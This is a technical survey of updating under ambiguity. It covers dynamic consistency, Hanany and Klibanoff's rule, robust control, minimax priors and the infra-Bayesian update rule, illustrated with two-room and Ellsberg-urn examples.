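| News, with commitment | Bets on blue if the ball is not green, and on "red or green" if it is | 6.67 |
| News, without commitment | Bets on "red or green" in both cases | 3.33 |

The news lets the committed agent put together a bet on "blue or green", which raises its worst case by 3.33. An agent that can't commit will switch to red when it hears that the ball is not green, which lowers the worst case by the same amount. The two effects cancel, so the agent does not care whether it hears the news. Siniscalchi also refers to an example with four states in which the lack of commitment removes only part of the value of information, so the agent still wants to look.

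An ambiguity-averse agent therefore does not always avoid information. In the two-room example, avoiding it is a sound decision given how the agent updates. If the agent gives up 0.05 to stay ignorant, it ends up with 0.45 under every prior, compared with 0.4 if it looks.

### Whether the agent should think again

The remaining objection is that a rational agent would revise its preferences and so would not need to bind itself. Siniscalchi accepts the test of reflection but thinks the theorist should apply it first, letting the agent reconsider for as long as it likes and studying only the preferences that remain. If the agent still prefers to bet on blue before the news and on red after it, objecting to how it copes amounts to objecting to its inconsistency. Siniscalchi also sees no objective difference between an urge to smoke and a disposition to switch bets, since both arise from processes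 in the brain.

This is a good answer to the charge that paying for ignorance is irrational in itself, but a less successful defence of the preferences that make the payment necessary. In the two rooms, where the later choices are worse under every prior, the agent would on reflection have a strong reason to change how it updates. The reason is stronger still for an artificial agent, because its designer can choose the updating rule. It is weaker in the urn, where the later choices are worse under some priors but not others.

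Al-Najjar and Weinstein predict that agents able to plan for every contingency would not stay ambiguity-averse once they noticed the problem. They think Ellsberg's subjects are misapplying a habit of caution that is sensible outside the laboratory, where someone who offers a bet on unknown odds often knows more than the person who accepts it, or can influence the odds. In an experiment with a sealed urn, the same caution is a mistake. Siniscalchi replies that the pattern is too common, across too many countries and age groups, for this to be the whole explanation, and that some experiments have tried to control for it.

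Al-Najjar and Weinstein published the final version of their critique, *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, in a 2009 special issue of *Economics and Philosophy*. The same issue carried Siniscalchi's reply and a paper by Gilboa, Schmeidler and Andrew Postlewaite. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein credit Gilboa, Schmeidler and the economist Truman Bewley with exposing important weaknesses in the foundations of economics. They agree that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how an agent should form them. They had also called these questions important in their original paper, but objected that ambiguity aversion theory answers them by treating dislike of ambiguity as a matter of taste.

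### Robust choice and the available options

In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees with the critics that nobody has shown ambiguity aversion to be rational, but doubts that the dynamic problems are fatal. One could equally argue that if it is rational, the difficulties are real and theorists will have to get used to them.

Nehring's own proposal starts from incomplete preferences, where the agent prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected utility under every prior, and otherwise suspends judgment. These preferences do not reverse when the agent updates each prior separately. When the agent must choose between options it cannot rank, it looks for the choice that all its priors together support best, a criterion Nehring calls robustness.

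What counts as robust depends on the other options. Nehring illustrates this with a version of Pascal's wager in which many rival gods each demand exclusive loyalty:

| | The god of the chosen faith exists | Another god exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow one faith | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Live a secular life | −10 | −10 | 0 |

The evidence for each god is the same, so picking any particular faith would be arbitrary. Picking one at random gives an expected payoff of $-11 + 20/m$ if one of $m$ gods exists, which is −10.2 with 25 faiths. A secular life is better than this, and it is also better if there is no god, so it is the robust choice. If a government banned all the faiths but one, this argument would no longer apply, and the agent could reasonably choose the remaining faith.

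This breaks a standard rule of rational choice, that removing options the agent would not have chosen should make no difference. Nehring thinks the rule is right for judgments about which option is better. But robustness is a property of choosing an option from a particular set, so it can change when other options are added or removed.

This view removes the reversal of preference in the two-room example. Before the toss, gambling in both rooms is better than playing safe in both under every prior. In room A, gambling is better under some priors and playing safe is better under others, so the agent has no preference between them. It can keep to its plan without acting against any preference.

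However, nothing in this account makes the agent do so. Nehring tentatively suggests that an agent toss a fair coin when it cannot rank two options. An agent that did this in each room would get 0.45 under every value of $t$, which is more than the 0.4 a maxmin agent gets but less than the 0.5 it could have had. Nehring's argument explains why a new choice in a new situation need not be a mistake, but the agent can still do worse by making it.

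### Which property people give up

Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that an error remains an error even when it is common, so how people behave cannot settle what is rational. Experiments can still show whether ambiguity-averse people tend to give up dynamic consistency or consequentialism, and whether they foresee their own reversals.

*Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, by Han Bleichrodt and four co-authors, reports an experiment with a hedge much like the one in the two rooms. A bag held 100 odd-numbered and 100 even-numbered cards. Each group had 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow, with the same unknown split in both. Each of 157 subjects chose one colour to bet on if the card drawn was odd and one if it was even, for a prize of 10 euros. Betting on blue for odd and yellow for even wins with 67 of the 200 cards whatever the split, while betting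 on red both times wins with 66.

The subjects then learned whether the card was odd or even and chose again. The hedge no longer worked, because red now had exactly 33 winning cards out of 100, while blue could have anywhere from 1 to 67.

In separate bets, 51 of the subjects had shown ambiguity aversion. Of these, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. Among the 66 ambiguity-neutral subjects, 21% violated each principle. The clearest evidence comes from the 22 ambiguity-averse subjects who hedged at first, of whom 17 switched to red after the news and only four kept their original bet.

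Many of the ambiguity-averse subjects who counted as consistent had bet on red throughout and so never used the hedge. If those choices do not count, only 17.6% of the ambiguity-averse subjects were dynamically consistent. Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort found a similar share, 14.5%, in 2012, in an experiment where subjects only imagined receiving the news.

The experiment has two limitations. The hedge's extra winning card was worth only 5 cents on average, so subjects had little reason to look for it. They also did not know they would choose a second time, so the results cannot distinguish naive planners from sophisticated ones.

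In *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity*, Georgalos (2016) set out to make that distinction. The ambiguity came from a Bingo Blower, a transparent box in which air keeps coloured balls moving. The 58 subjects could see all three colours but could not count the 20 balls. They could also see that nobody was changing the odds, which makes the kind of suspicion Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe less likely.

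Each subject worked through 60 problems. In each one, they divided tokens among the three colours, then learned that the ball was not one of those colours, lost the tokens they had put on that colour, and could redistribute the rest. They knew about both stages in advance.

Georgalos fitted four models to each subject's choices. One was expected utility with Bayes' rule, and the other three were naive, sophisticated and resolute alpha-maxmin planners. A resolute planner keeps to its first allocation whatever it learns. The share of subjects that each model fits best depends on the criterion used to compare them, because the Bayesian criterion penalises the extra parameters of the alpha-maxmin models more heavily than the Akaike criterion does.

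| Criterion | Expected utility | Sophisticated | Naive | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akaike | 28% | 34% | 21% | 17% |
| Bayesian | 53% | 24% | 12% | 10% |

By either criterion, sophisticated planners are the largest group among the subjects who do not fit expected utility. About three quarters of those subjects are sophisticated or naive, so they keep consequentialism and give up dynamic consistency, as did most subjects who hedged in Rotterdam. In a revised analysis of the same data, Georgalos (2020) rejects Bayesian updating for more than half of the subjects and again finds that most ambiguity-sensitive subjects are sophisticated.

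These results count somewhat against the prediction that people who can plan ahead will stop being ambiguity-averse. They don't test it directly, because nobody explained the inconsistency to the subjects and asked them to reconsider. The classification also assumes that each person's preferences take particular mathematical forms and that nobody changes type during the session.

Caferra, Hey and colleagues ran a similar two-stage experiment in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, with a computer display in place of the blower. A significant proportion of their participants fitted the resolute, sophisticated or expected-utility models, and short-sighted choices were slightly more common in sessions without payment. Caferra and colleagues count sophisticated planners as dynamically consistent because these planners do what they planned. By the definition used for the two rooms, such a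 planner is still inconsistent, because it knows it would abandon the plan it would most like to follow.

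## Updating that depends on the plan

A sophisticated planner takes its later reversals as given and plans around them. An agent can instead prevent them by letting its plan affect how it updates. This lets it keep its original set of priors and carry out the plan it likes best. But it gives up consequentialism, because its choice in room A depends on what it would have done in room B.

### Risks the agent has already borne

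Several economists had argued that agents who depart from expected utility will abandon their plans and that others can exploit this. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, replied that this argument assumes consequentialism. Consequentialism here means discarding every part of the decision tree except what follows from the agent's current position, then applying the agent's original preferences to what remains. This is harmless for an expected-utility agent, but it discards information that matters to an agent whose preferences depend on how the branches fit together.

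Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, quote Machina's view that a risk an agent has run but that did not materialise is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", which does not make it irrelevant. Machina's example is a mother who has one treat for two children and would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. If she considered only the future, she would want to toss again after every toss. Instead she gives the treat to the winner, because the loser has already had a fair chance.

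Gul and Lantto suspect that such examples depend on fairness and an indivisible prize, so they may matter less for a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. They propose a weaker form of consequentialism. If a risk has passed without changing what the agent can obtain, the agent should still be willing to choose what it would have chosen at the start. The mother violates even this requirement, but the agent in the two rooms does not, because it can no longer hedge after the coin toss.

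Under Machina's rule, the agent compares whole plans at every point, assuming that in the branches it did not reach, it would have done what it had planned. In room A it gambles, because gambling in both rooms is worth 0.5, while playing safe in A and gambling in B is worth 0.3. Room B matters to this choice only because the same $t$ governs both rooms, not because of fairness.

The agent also has to remember its plan. Suppose the safe option yields 0.5. Then gambling in both rooms and playing safe in both are each worth 0.5, but gambling only in A is worth 0.35. An agent that forgot its plan and treated either action as acceptable in each room could end up gambling only in A.

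### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen calls an agent resolute if it adopts a plan and then makes its later choices according to that plan. In *The feasibility of resolute choice*, a chapter of the 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, he argues that a sophisticated planner will sometimes pay someone else to do what it could have done for itself. In the two rooms, a sophisticated planner that pays 0.05 for a lock on the safe option gets 0.45, while a resolute agent gambles without the lock and gets 0.5 under every prior.

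According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen wants a plan that the agent can defend both when it makes the plan and when it carries it out. The agent can easily defend the two-room plan before the toss. In room A the plan is harder to defend, because the agent gains nothing from a gamble in a room it will never enter. It might reason that it will face many such choices and that keeping its plans will work out better in the long run. But if it judges this one choice by its updated interval for $t$, it still prefers to play safe.

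### Hanany and Klibanoff's rule

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, remove that conflict by changing the updated beliefs. Their agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of its priors, chosen so that the plan is still optimal when the agent reaches the next decision. The infra-Bayesian update rule, from AI safety research, is meant to do the same.

Suppose the agent has chosen a plan $g$ by the maxmin rule and then learns that event $E$ has occurred. The version of the rule that discards the fewest priors works as follows:

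1. The agent lists the available plans that match $g$ everywhere outside $E$. These differ from $g$ only in what the agent does now.
2. It finds the priors under which $g$ has at least as high an expected utility as every plan on the list. These priors support the plan.
3. It updates each supporting prior by Bayes' rule and notes the lowest expected utility that any of them gives $g$.
4. It returns to the original set and keeps every prior that, once updated, gives $g$ at least that much. It discards the others.
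5. It applies the maxmin rule to the priors it has kept.

In room A, the only alternative to the plan, apart from mixtures of the two, is to play safe in A and gamble in B. The plan is at least as good if

$$\tfrac12 t + \tfrac12(1-t) \;\geq\; \tfrac12(0.4) + \tfrac12(1-t),$$

which holds when $t \geq 0.4$. The lowest value these priors give the gamble in room A is 0.4, so the agent keeps every $t$ from 0.4 to 0.8. The gamble's worst case is now 0.4, the same as the safe option. In room B, the same steps leave every $t$ from 0.2 to 0.6, and the gamble's worst case is again 0.4. The planned gamble ties with safe play in both rooms, so the agent has no reason to abandon it.

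Hanany and Klibanoff also allow smaller sets. The agent could keep only values of $t$ from 0.5 to 0.8 in room A and from 0.2 to 0.5 in room B. The gamble would then be worth 0.5 in either room, and the agent would strictly prefer it.

Some problems make a tie unavoidable. Hanany and Klibanoff give an example with Ellsberg's urn, in which one option pays 1 on red, 2 on blue and 1 on green, and another pays 3, 0 and 1. The agent plans to choose an even mixture of the two, which pays 2, 1 and 1. This is worth 4/3 whatever the urn contains, more than either option or any other mixture. Suppose the agent then learns that the ball is not green, and let $\beta$ be the lowest probability of red in its updated set. If $\beta$ is below 1/2, the agent prefers a different mixture, which pays 1.5 on red or blue, and if $\beta$ is above 1/2, it prefers the option that pays 3 on red. The plan is acceptable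 only if $\beta = 1/2$, and then it ties with both alternatives at 1.5. Therefore, no rule for updating sets of priors can guarantee that a strict preference for the plan stays strict.

For a rectangular set, the rule discards no priors, so it gives the same result as prior-by-prior updating. In *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2009) extend the approach to other ambiguity-averse preferences and to regret-based preferences.

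### Why the beliefs must depend on the options

The rule can preserve both of Ellsberg's preferences, which no earlier rule for updating sets of priors could do. In the urn where the probability of blue lies between 1/6 and 1/2, prior-by-prior updating after "not green" gives red a probability between 2/5 and 2/3. Hanany and Klibanoff's agent keeps a different part of this range depending on what green would have paid:

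| | Green pays 0 | Green pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned bet | Red | Blue |
| Probability of red, with only the two bets available | 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| Probability of red, with a third option that pays 0.55 on red or blue | 0.55 to 0.67 | 0.40 to 0.45 |

With only two bets available, the agent could avoid this dependence by always giving red a probability of one half. The third option, which follows an example of Hanany and Klibanoff's, rules this out. It doesn't change the best plan in either column, but the two ranges no longer overlap, so no single belief works for both columns.

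Hanany and Klibanoff prove that every consistent rule for maxmin agents must sometimes depend on the available options as well as the plan. In the two-room example, if the safe option pays 0.49, the agent plans to gamble, and in room A it discards every $t$ below 0.49. If the safe option pays 0.51, the agent plans to play safe and keeps the whole interval from 0.2 to 0.8. Changing a payoff unrelated to $t$ by 0.02 therefore greatly changes what the agent believes about $t$.

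An updating rule can depend on the available options without depending on which of several equally good plans the agent chose, but the updated beliefs may then contain very little ambiguity. In one of Hanany and Klibanoff's examples, the updated probability of a state ranges from 0.125 to 0.6 after one optimal plan and from 0.6 to about 0.78 after another. A rule that ignores the choice of plan must use 0.6, the only value in both ranges.

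### The sunk-cost objection

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that this approach makes an agent respond to costs it can no longer recover. In their example, a third of the balls in the urn are red and the rest are blue or green in any proportion. The agent can first pay a cost, which raises its payoff on green from 0 to 10. It then learns whether the ball is green and, if not, bets on red or blue for 10. If the cost is 3, the plans have these worst cases:

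| Plan | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Pay, then bet on blue | 3.67 |
| Pay, then bet on red | 0.33 |
| Don't pay, then bet on red | 3.33 |
| Don't pay, then bet on blue | 0 |

The agent pays and plans to bet on blue unless the cost is above 10/3, in which case it doesn't pay and plans to bet on red. Once the agent knows that the ball is not green, its evidence is the same in both cases. Having paid lowers both bets' payoffs by the same amount, yet a consistent agent bets on blue if it has paid and on red if it hasn't. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to letting money already spent affect a decision, a mistake that economics teachers warn students about.

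They also object that the agent's beliefs depend on whether it paid. To make the agent willing to bet on blue after paying, the update discards the priors under which fewer than a sixth of the balls are blue. After "not green", the probability of blue then ranges from 1/3 to 2/3 if the agent has paid and from 0 to 2/3 if it hasn't. This is enough to support the planned bet if the agent has to name one colour. But Hanany and Klibanoff let it choose at random, and a coin toss between the colours would then beat the planned bet. By their definition, the range is 1/2 to 2/3 after paying and 0 to 1/2 otherwise, so the two sets of beliefs share only the probability 1/2.

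Al-Najjar and Weinstein think beliefs should change only in response to facts. If the original set of priors represented the agent's uncertainty about the urn, the agent has no good reason to discard some priors after paying and others after not paying. They also call the method circular, because agents normally update to find out what to do, but this agent has to know what to do before it can update.

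A practical objection is that Hanany and Klibanoff's agent must find the best plan for the whole tree before it can update. This may take exponentially more work than a Bayesian agent needs, since a Bayesian agent can wait to see what happens and then work out its best action for that case alone. After updating, Hanany and Klibanoff's agent simply follows the plan it has already found. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) provides algorithms that make the updating easy to carry out, but the updating still depends on the original plan and the available options.

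### Siniscalchi's defence and misgivings

Siniscalchi replies that an agent that gives up consequentialism is supposed to let its context affect its later preferences. Al-Najjar and Weinstein may dislike this, but it involves no logical inconsistency. The cost has no direct effect on the agent's later choice. Even if it were zero, the agent's choices after paying and after not paying would differ in the same way. The cost affects only which of the two situations the agent reaches. Those situations differ in the payoff the agent would have received on green.

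This answers the accusation about sunk costs better than the one about beliefs, and Siniscalchi himself has doubts about the latter. Suppose an urn of 90 balls holds 30 red ones, at most 30 blue ones, and the rest green. One ball is drawn, and if it is not green, the agent bets on red or blue. If green pays 0, the agent plans to bet on red. After learning "not green", it keeps every prior, so the probability of blue can be anything from 0 to 1/2. If green pays 1, betting on blue is an optimal plan, because it wins with probability 2/3 whatever the mix of blue and green. To stay willing to carry out that plan, the agent must discard every prior except the one with 30 balls of each colour. The same news about the same urn therefore leaves the agent with a wide range of probabilities in one case and a single probability in the other.

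Ellsberg and most later writers treat ambiguity as a matter of the amount and quality of the agent's information. Siniscalchi therefore considers this dependence a serious drawback to accept in exchange for dynamic consistency. The payoff the agent has missed adds nothing to its information, because the agent knew that payoff all along. The difficulty is also specific to ambiguity, because an agent whose choices reflect a single probability for each event can give up consequentialism without changing its mind about which events are more likely.

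Part of the objection disappears if the updated set describes only how the agent will choose, which is how Epstein and Schneider interpret the rectangular hull. In room A, the agent can still believe that $t$ may be 0.2 while choosing as though it were at least 0.4. This is easier to justify in the two-room example, where every prior favours the original plan, than in the urn example.

### Robust control and the chosen plan

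Hansen and Sargent's work on robust control includes another method in which updating depends on the plan. Besides the multiplier preferences described earlier, they use a version that sets a total budget of relative entropy for how far the true model can be from a reference model. Nature can divide this budget among the branches of the tree.

For example, suppose the reference model gives the gamble an even chance in each room and the coin is fair under every model. Nature has just enough budget to lower the chance to 0.42 in both rooms, or to about 0.387 in one room if it leaves the other alone. Gambling in both rooms is then worth 0.42, gambling in only one is worth about 0.394, and playing safe is worth 0.4, so the agent plans to gamble in both. With prior-by-prior updating, once the agent was in room A it would have to allow for a chance of 0.387 there, so it would play safe instead.

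Hansen and Sargent avoid the reversal by keeping track of the budget. The agent works out how Nature would divide the budget between the rooms to do the most damage to the chosen plan. Here, the split is equal. When the agent enters room A, it allows Nature only that room's share. The gamble's worst case is still 0.42, so the agent carries out its plan.

That share depends on the plan. If the agent had planned to gamble only in A, Nature would have used its whole budget there, and the agent would value the same gamble at 0.387. The method therefore preserves the chosen plan but not the agent's ranking of other plans. Hanany and Klibanoff, following Epstein and Schneider, describe a consistency condition of this kind, which compares the chosen plan with every alternative, including unavailable ones. They prove that no method of updating sets of priors can always satisfy it. Multiplier preferences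 do not require tracking Nature's budget, because they penalize each departure from the reference model instead of limiting the total.

### Least favourable priors

A minimax rule minimises either the worst expected loss or the worst expected regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best result possible if the truth were known. In July 2026, Lim and Park worked out what a statistician who follows such a rule must do after seeing the data. They used the least favourable prior, the one for which a worst-case plan is also the best Bayesian plan.

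They picture a game in which Nature picks a prior and the statistician picks a rule for turning data into decisions. If the game has an equilibrium, Nature's choice is a least favourable prior $\pi^*$ and the statistician's minimax rule $\delta^*$ is the best response to it. Lim and Park prove that, after observing data $z$,

$$\delta^*(z) \in \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*(\cdot \mid z)}[u(a, \theta)],$$

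where $a$ is an action, $\theta$ is the unknown truth and $\pi^*(\cdot \mid z)$ is the least favourable prior after updating by Bayes' rule. This holds for all data except those to which $\pi^*$ gives probability zero. Any later criterion that is consistent with the minimax rule must therefore accept the action that a Bayesian with this updated prior would take.

In the two-room example, the values of $t$ that give a least favourable prior, from 0.4 to 0.6, are exactly those that Hanany and Klibanoff's agent keeps in both rooms. Their rule keeps more values in each room because it only has to support the plan in the room the agent is in, while a least favourable prior has to support the whole plan.

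The updated prior may be one that nobody would believe. Lim and Park illustrate this with a medical example from the economist Jörg Stoye. Of 1,000 patients given one treatment, 550 recover, and of 100 given another, 99 recover. The rule that minimises worst-case regret scores each treatment by how many more than half of its patients recover. The first scores 50 and the second 49, so the rule selects the first. Under every least favourable prior, the recovery rates differ by about 0.023, but the observed difference is 0.44, with a standard error below 0.02.

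The example is extreme, since the rule assumes that a fair coin assigns each patient, and a fair coin would almost never produce such unequal groups. But in simulations with 1,000 patients, Lim and Park also find a non-negligible chance that the rule rejects a treatment that a standard 5% significance test favours, especially when recovery rates are close to 0 or 1.

Another of their examples does not need such an unlikely split. An official has two studies of a policy, each with a standard error of 1. The true effect in the first study's population may differ from the effect in the target population by up to 2, and in the second's by up to 1. The minimax-regret rule ignores the first study. If the first study estimates an effect of 5 and the second an effect of −0.05, the rule rejects the policy. Most officials would want to override their own rule here, because subtracting both the usual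 95% margin and the possible difference of 2 from the first estimate still leaves an effect of about 1.

Lim and Park instead propose criteria that apply the worst case after each observation and then average the results. A sophisticated planner uses these criteria, and an agent that used one of them with the full interval for $t$ would play safe in both rooms.

An agent that keeps to its minimax plan needs worst-case reasoning only to choose the plan. After that, it can act like a Bayesian with a single prior. In room A, it gambles as if it were certain that $t$ was 0.5, even though $t$ could be 0.2. Hanany and Klibanoff's agent still takes a minimum there, but only over priors that cannot make it abandon the plan.

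Neither method covers choices the agent did not plan for. Suppose that after the toss, someone unexpectedly replaces both options with a sure 0.3 and a bet that wins with probability $t$. If the agent uses the set left by Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, it takes the bet in room A, where the bet's worst case is 0.4, and the sure 0.3 in room B, where the bet's worst case is 0.2. The coin toss gave it no information about $t$, and with its original set it would take the sure 0.3 in either room.

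## The infra-Bayesian update rule

Hanany and Klibanoff's agent keeps to its plan by discarding some of its priors. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory from AI safety research, the agent keeps to its plan without discarding any. For each prior, it records what the plan would have earned under that prior in the branches the agent did not reach.

### Hypotheses that leave most of the world out

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, developed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose models do not include the true world. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), they explain that most guarantees for learning agents assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes its environment exactly.

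Kosoy and Appel therefore require the agent to learn only some properties of its environment. Suppose an agent is predicting a sequence of bits that is too complex to model, except that every second bit is 0. The agent can still learn that property. Its hypothesis is the set of all distributions that have the property, and it values a policy by the lowest expected reward the policy gets under any of them. If the true environment has the property, the policy's expected reward is at least that high.

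So far this is the maxmin rule with a set of priors. Daniel Filan, interviewing Kosoy on the podcast AXRP (episode 14, 2022), describes the new contribution as a coherent way to combine such sets with an update rule and sequential decisions. A further aim, mentioned in an earlier AXRP episode (2021), is to handle environments that can simulate what the agent will do and treat it accordingly.

Kosoy and Appel set dynamic consistency as the first requirement for the theory. Kosoy later gave the practical reason that researchers judge a learning algorithm by how well it does according to its starting beliefs, so an algorithm built to that standard should stay consistent with them.

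Kosoy and Appel could not find a good update rule for plain sets of environments, so they added more information to the sets.

### What a plain set of priors loses

Their introduction shows what is missing with a small game. The agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in:

| Environment | Coin heads, says "heads" | Coin heads, says "tails" | Coin tails, says "heads" | Coin tails, says "tails" |
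|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reverse heads | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Always saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, so its worst case is 0.5. Matching the coin is worth 1 and 0.25, so its worst case is 0.25. Among policies that do not randomise, always saying "tails" has the highest worst-case value.

Suppose the coin lands heads. With prior-by-prior updating, each word earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer "tails". This update leaves out what the plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails. Weighted by the one-half chance of tails, those earnings are 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. If the agent adds them to half of what each word earns after heads, "heads" is worth 1 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, while "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75.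 The worst cases are again 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent says "tails" as planned.

Kosoy and Appel's agent also keeps track of how well each prior predicted the observation, which prior-by-prior updating ignores. If one prior gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, the first has a total weight of 0.5 after the update and the second has 0.01.

On its own, this scaling would be counterproductive, because small weights produce small values, so the prior that gave the observation the lowest probability would usually determine the worst case. The added amounts correct for this, because when a prior assigns the observation a low probability, most of the expected value under that prior comes from other branches.

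### Infradistributions

The basic object is a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$, which Kosoy and Appel call an a-measure. Here $\mu$ is a probability distribution, $\lambda \geq 0$ is its weight and $b \geq 0$ is a constant. The a-measure assigns a payoff function $f$ the value $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$.

An infradistribution $\Psi$ is a set of these pairs. It values $f$ by its lower expectation,

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_\Psi[f] = \inf_{(\lambda\mu,\,b)\in\Psi} \big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b\big),$$

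where the infimum is in effect the minimum. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the set must give a sure payoff of 0 the value 0 and a sure payoff of 1 the value 1. An ordinary set of priors is the special case in which every weight is 1 and every constant is 0.

The full definition also requires the set to be closed and convex, and to contain every pair that could be added without changing any lower expectation. Two infradistributions that assign the same value to every payoff function are therefore the same set, so an infradistribution can be described by those values alone. Any rule for valuing payoff functions defines an infradistribution if it meets a continuity condition, values the constant payoffs 0 and 1 at 0 and 1, never assigns a lower value when payoffs rise, and values a mixture of two payoff functions at no less than the average of their separate values. The last condition allows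 mixing to act as a hedge, whereas a single probability distribution always values the mixture at exactly the average.

### The update in the two rooms

Suppose the agent observes an event $L$, and its plan would have earned $g$ if $L$ had not happened. It updates in three steps:

1. It restricts each measure to $L$, without scaling it back up.
2. It adds to each constant the expected value of $g$ on the branches that $L$ rules out.
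3. It shifts and rescales the whole set so that sure payoffs of 0 and 1 again have the values 0 and 1.

In symbols, each pair changes as follows:

$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \frac{1}{P}\Big(\lambda\mu|_L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[g\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{not }L}] - v_0\Big).$$

$v_0$ is the original lower expectation of a plan that earns 0 on $L$ and $g$ elsewhere. $P$ is how much $v_0$ would rise if the plan earned 1 on $L$ instead.

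In the two-room example, the agent starts with one pair for each $t$ from 0.2 to 0.8, with weight 1 and constant 0. When it enters room A, each measure keeps half its weight. If the agent would have gambled in room B, the constant becomes $\tfrac12(1-t)$. If it would have played safe there, the constant is $\tfrac12(0.4) = 0.2$. Before the third step, its options in room A have these worst-case values:

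| What the agent would have done in B | Constant if $t = 0.2$ | Constant if $t = 0.8$ | Gamble in A | Play safe in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Play safe | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

An agent that planned to gamble in both rooms still prefers to gamble when it reaches room A, because its options there have the same values that the whole plans had before the toss.

After rescaling, the first row becomes 0.8 for the gamble and 0.4 for safe play. Every $t$ is still in the set with its full weight, but now has an added constant of $0.8 - t$. The result has the same form as the variational preferences described earlier, in which Nature incurs a penalty for choosing an implausible model. Nature may still choose $t = 0.2$, but doing so adds 0.6 to the agent's value. Hanany and Klibanoff's rule would discard that $t$.

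If the agent would have played safe in B, the constants all become 0 after rescaling. The gamble is then worth 0.2, as it is under prior-by-prior updating. The constants also make no difference to the choice if the agent starts with the rectangular hull, where the gamble in B doesn't hedge against anything.

### Why the plan survives

The proof of consistency is short. For any pair in the set, the value of a continuation $f$ after the second step is

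$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f\,\mathbf{1}_L] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[g\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{not }L}] + b.$$

This is the value that the same pair originally gave to the whole plan "$f$ on $L$ and $g$ elsewhere". The update has moved part of the total from the measure to the constant, so the minimum over all pairs has not changed either. The third step subtracts the same $v_0$ from every option and divides by the same $P$, which gives

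$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_\Psi[f \text{ on } L,\; g \text{ elsewhere}] = v_0 + P\;\underline{\mathbb{E}}_{\Psi|L}[f].$$

In room A, for example, $0.5 = 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8$ and $0.3 = 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.4$. As long as $P$ is positive, after the observation the agent ranks continuations exactly as it ranked the corresponding plans at the start. *Proofs Section 2.3 (Updates, Decision Theory)* extends the argument to agents that act over long histories. It joins each later policy to what the agent does off that history, carries out the first two steps, and checks the rescaling.

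With a single prior, $P$ is the probability of the observation. With several priors, $P$ also depends on $g$. In the Ellsberg urn where the probability of blue lies between 1/6 and 1/2, $P$ for "not green" is 1/2 if green pays 0 and 5/6 if green pays 1. The updated values of bets on red and blue are 2/3 and 1/3 in the first case, and 2/5 and 3/5 in the second. The agent therefore keeps both of Ellsberg's preferences, but gives up consequentialism to do so. Appel suggests reading $P$ as a measure of how much the agent has at stake after the observation, given what happens if the observation does not occur.

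An agent can also hold several infradistributions as rival hypotheses and give them ordinary probabilities. It then averages their worst-case values, weighted by those probabilities. When it observes something, it updates each hypothesis separately and multiplies its probability by that hypothesis's $P$, as a Bayesian would multiply by the likelihood. If nothing the agent does from now on matters under a hypothesis, that hypothesis has a $P$ of 0 and drops out of the average.

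### Choosing the whole policy first

An agent in room A should take opposite actions in the two rows of the room table, although its evidence and options are the same in both. The agent therefore can't update until it knows what it would have done in room B, whereas a Bayesian never needs this information.

The agent also can't find the best policy by checking one room at a time. Suppose it starts with the policy of playing safe in both rooms, which is worth 0.4. Gambling in both rooms is worth 0.5, but gambling in only one is worth less than 0.4. So when the agent checks either room, assuming safe play in the other, it finds that safe play is better and keeps the worse policy.

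The consistency theorem allows for this, because it compares only policies that differ after a single history. To be sure of getting 0.5, the agent has to compare whole policies before the toss:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \underline{\mathbb{E}}_{\Psi(\pi)}[u],$$

where $u$ is its utility and $\Psi(\pi)$ describes what may happen if it follows $\pi$. Once it has chosen $\pi^*$, the update will never give it a reason to leave it.

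The search can take a lot of computation, since twenty rooms with two actions in each give more than a million policies. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy and Appel now recommend over their own introduction, describes a more manageable class of problems called supra-MDPs. These closely resemble the rectangular models that engineers use, and Gelb gives an algorithm for finding an optimal policy over a finite number of steps. The two rooms, with one $t$ for both, do not have this structure.

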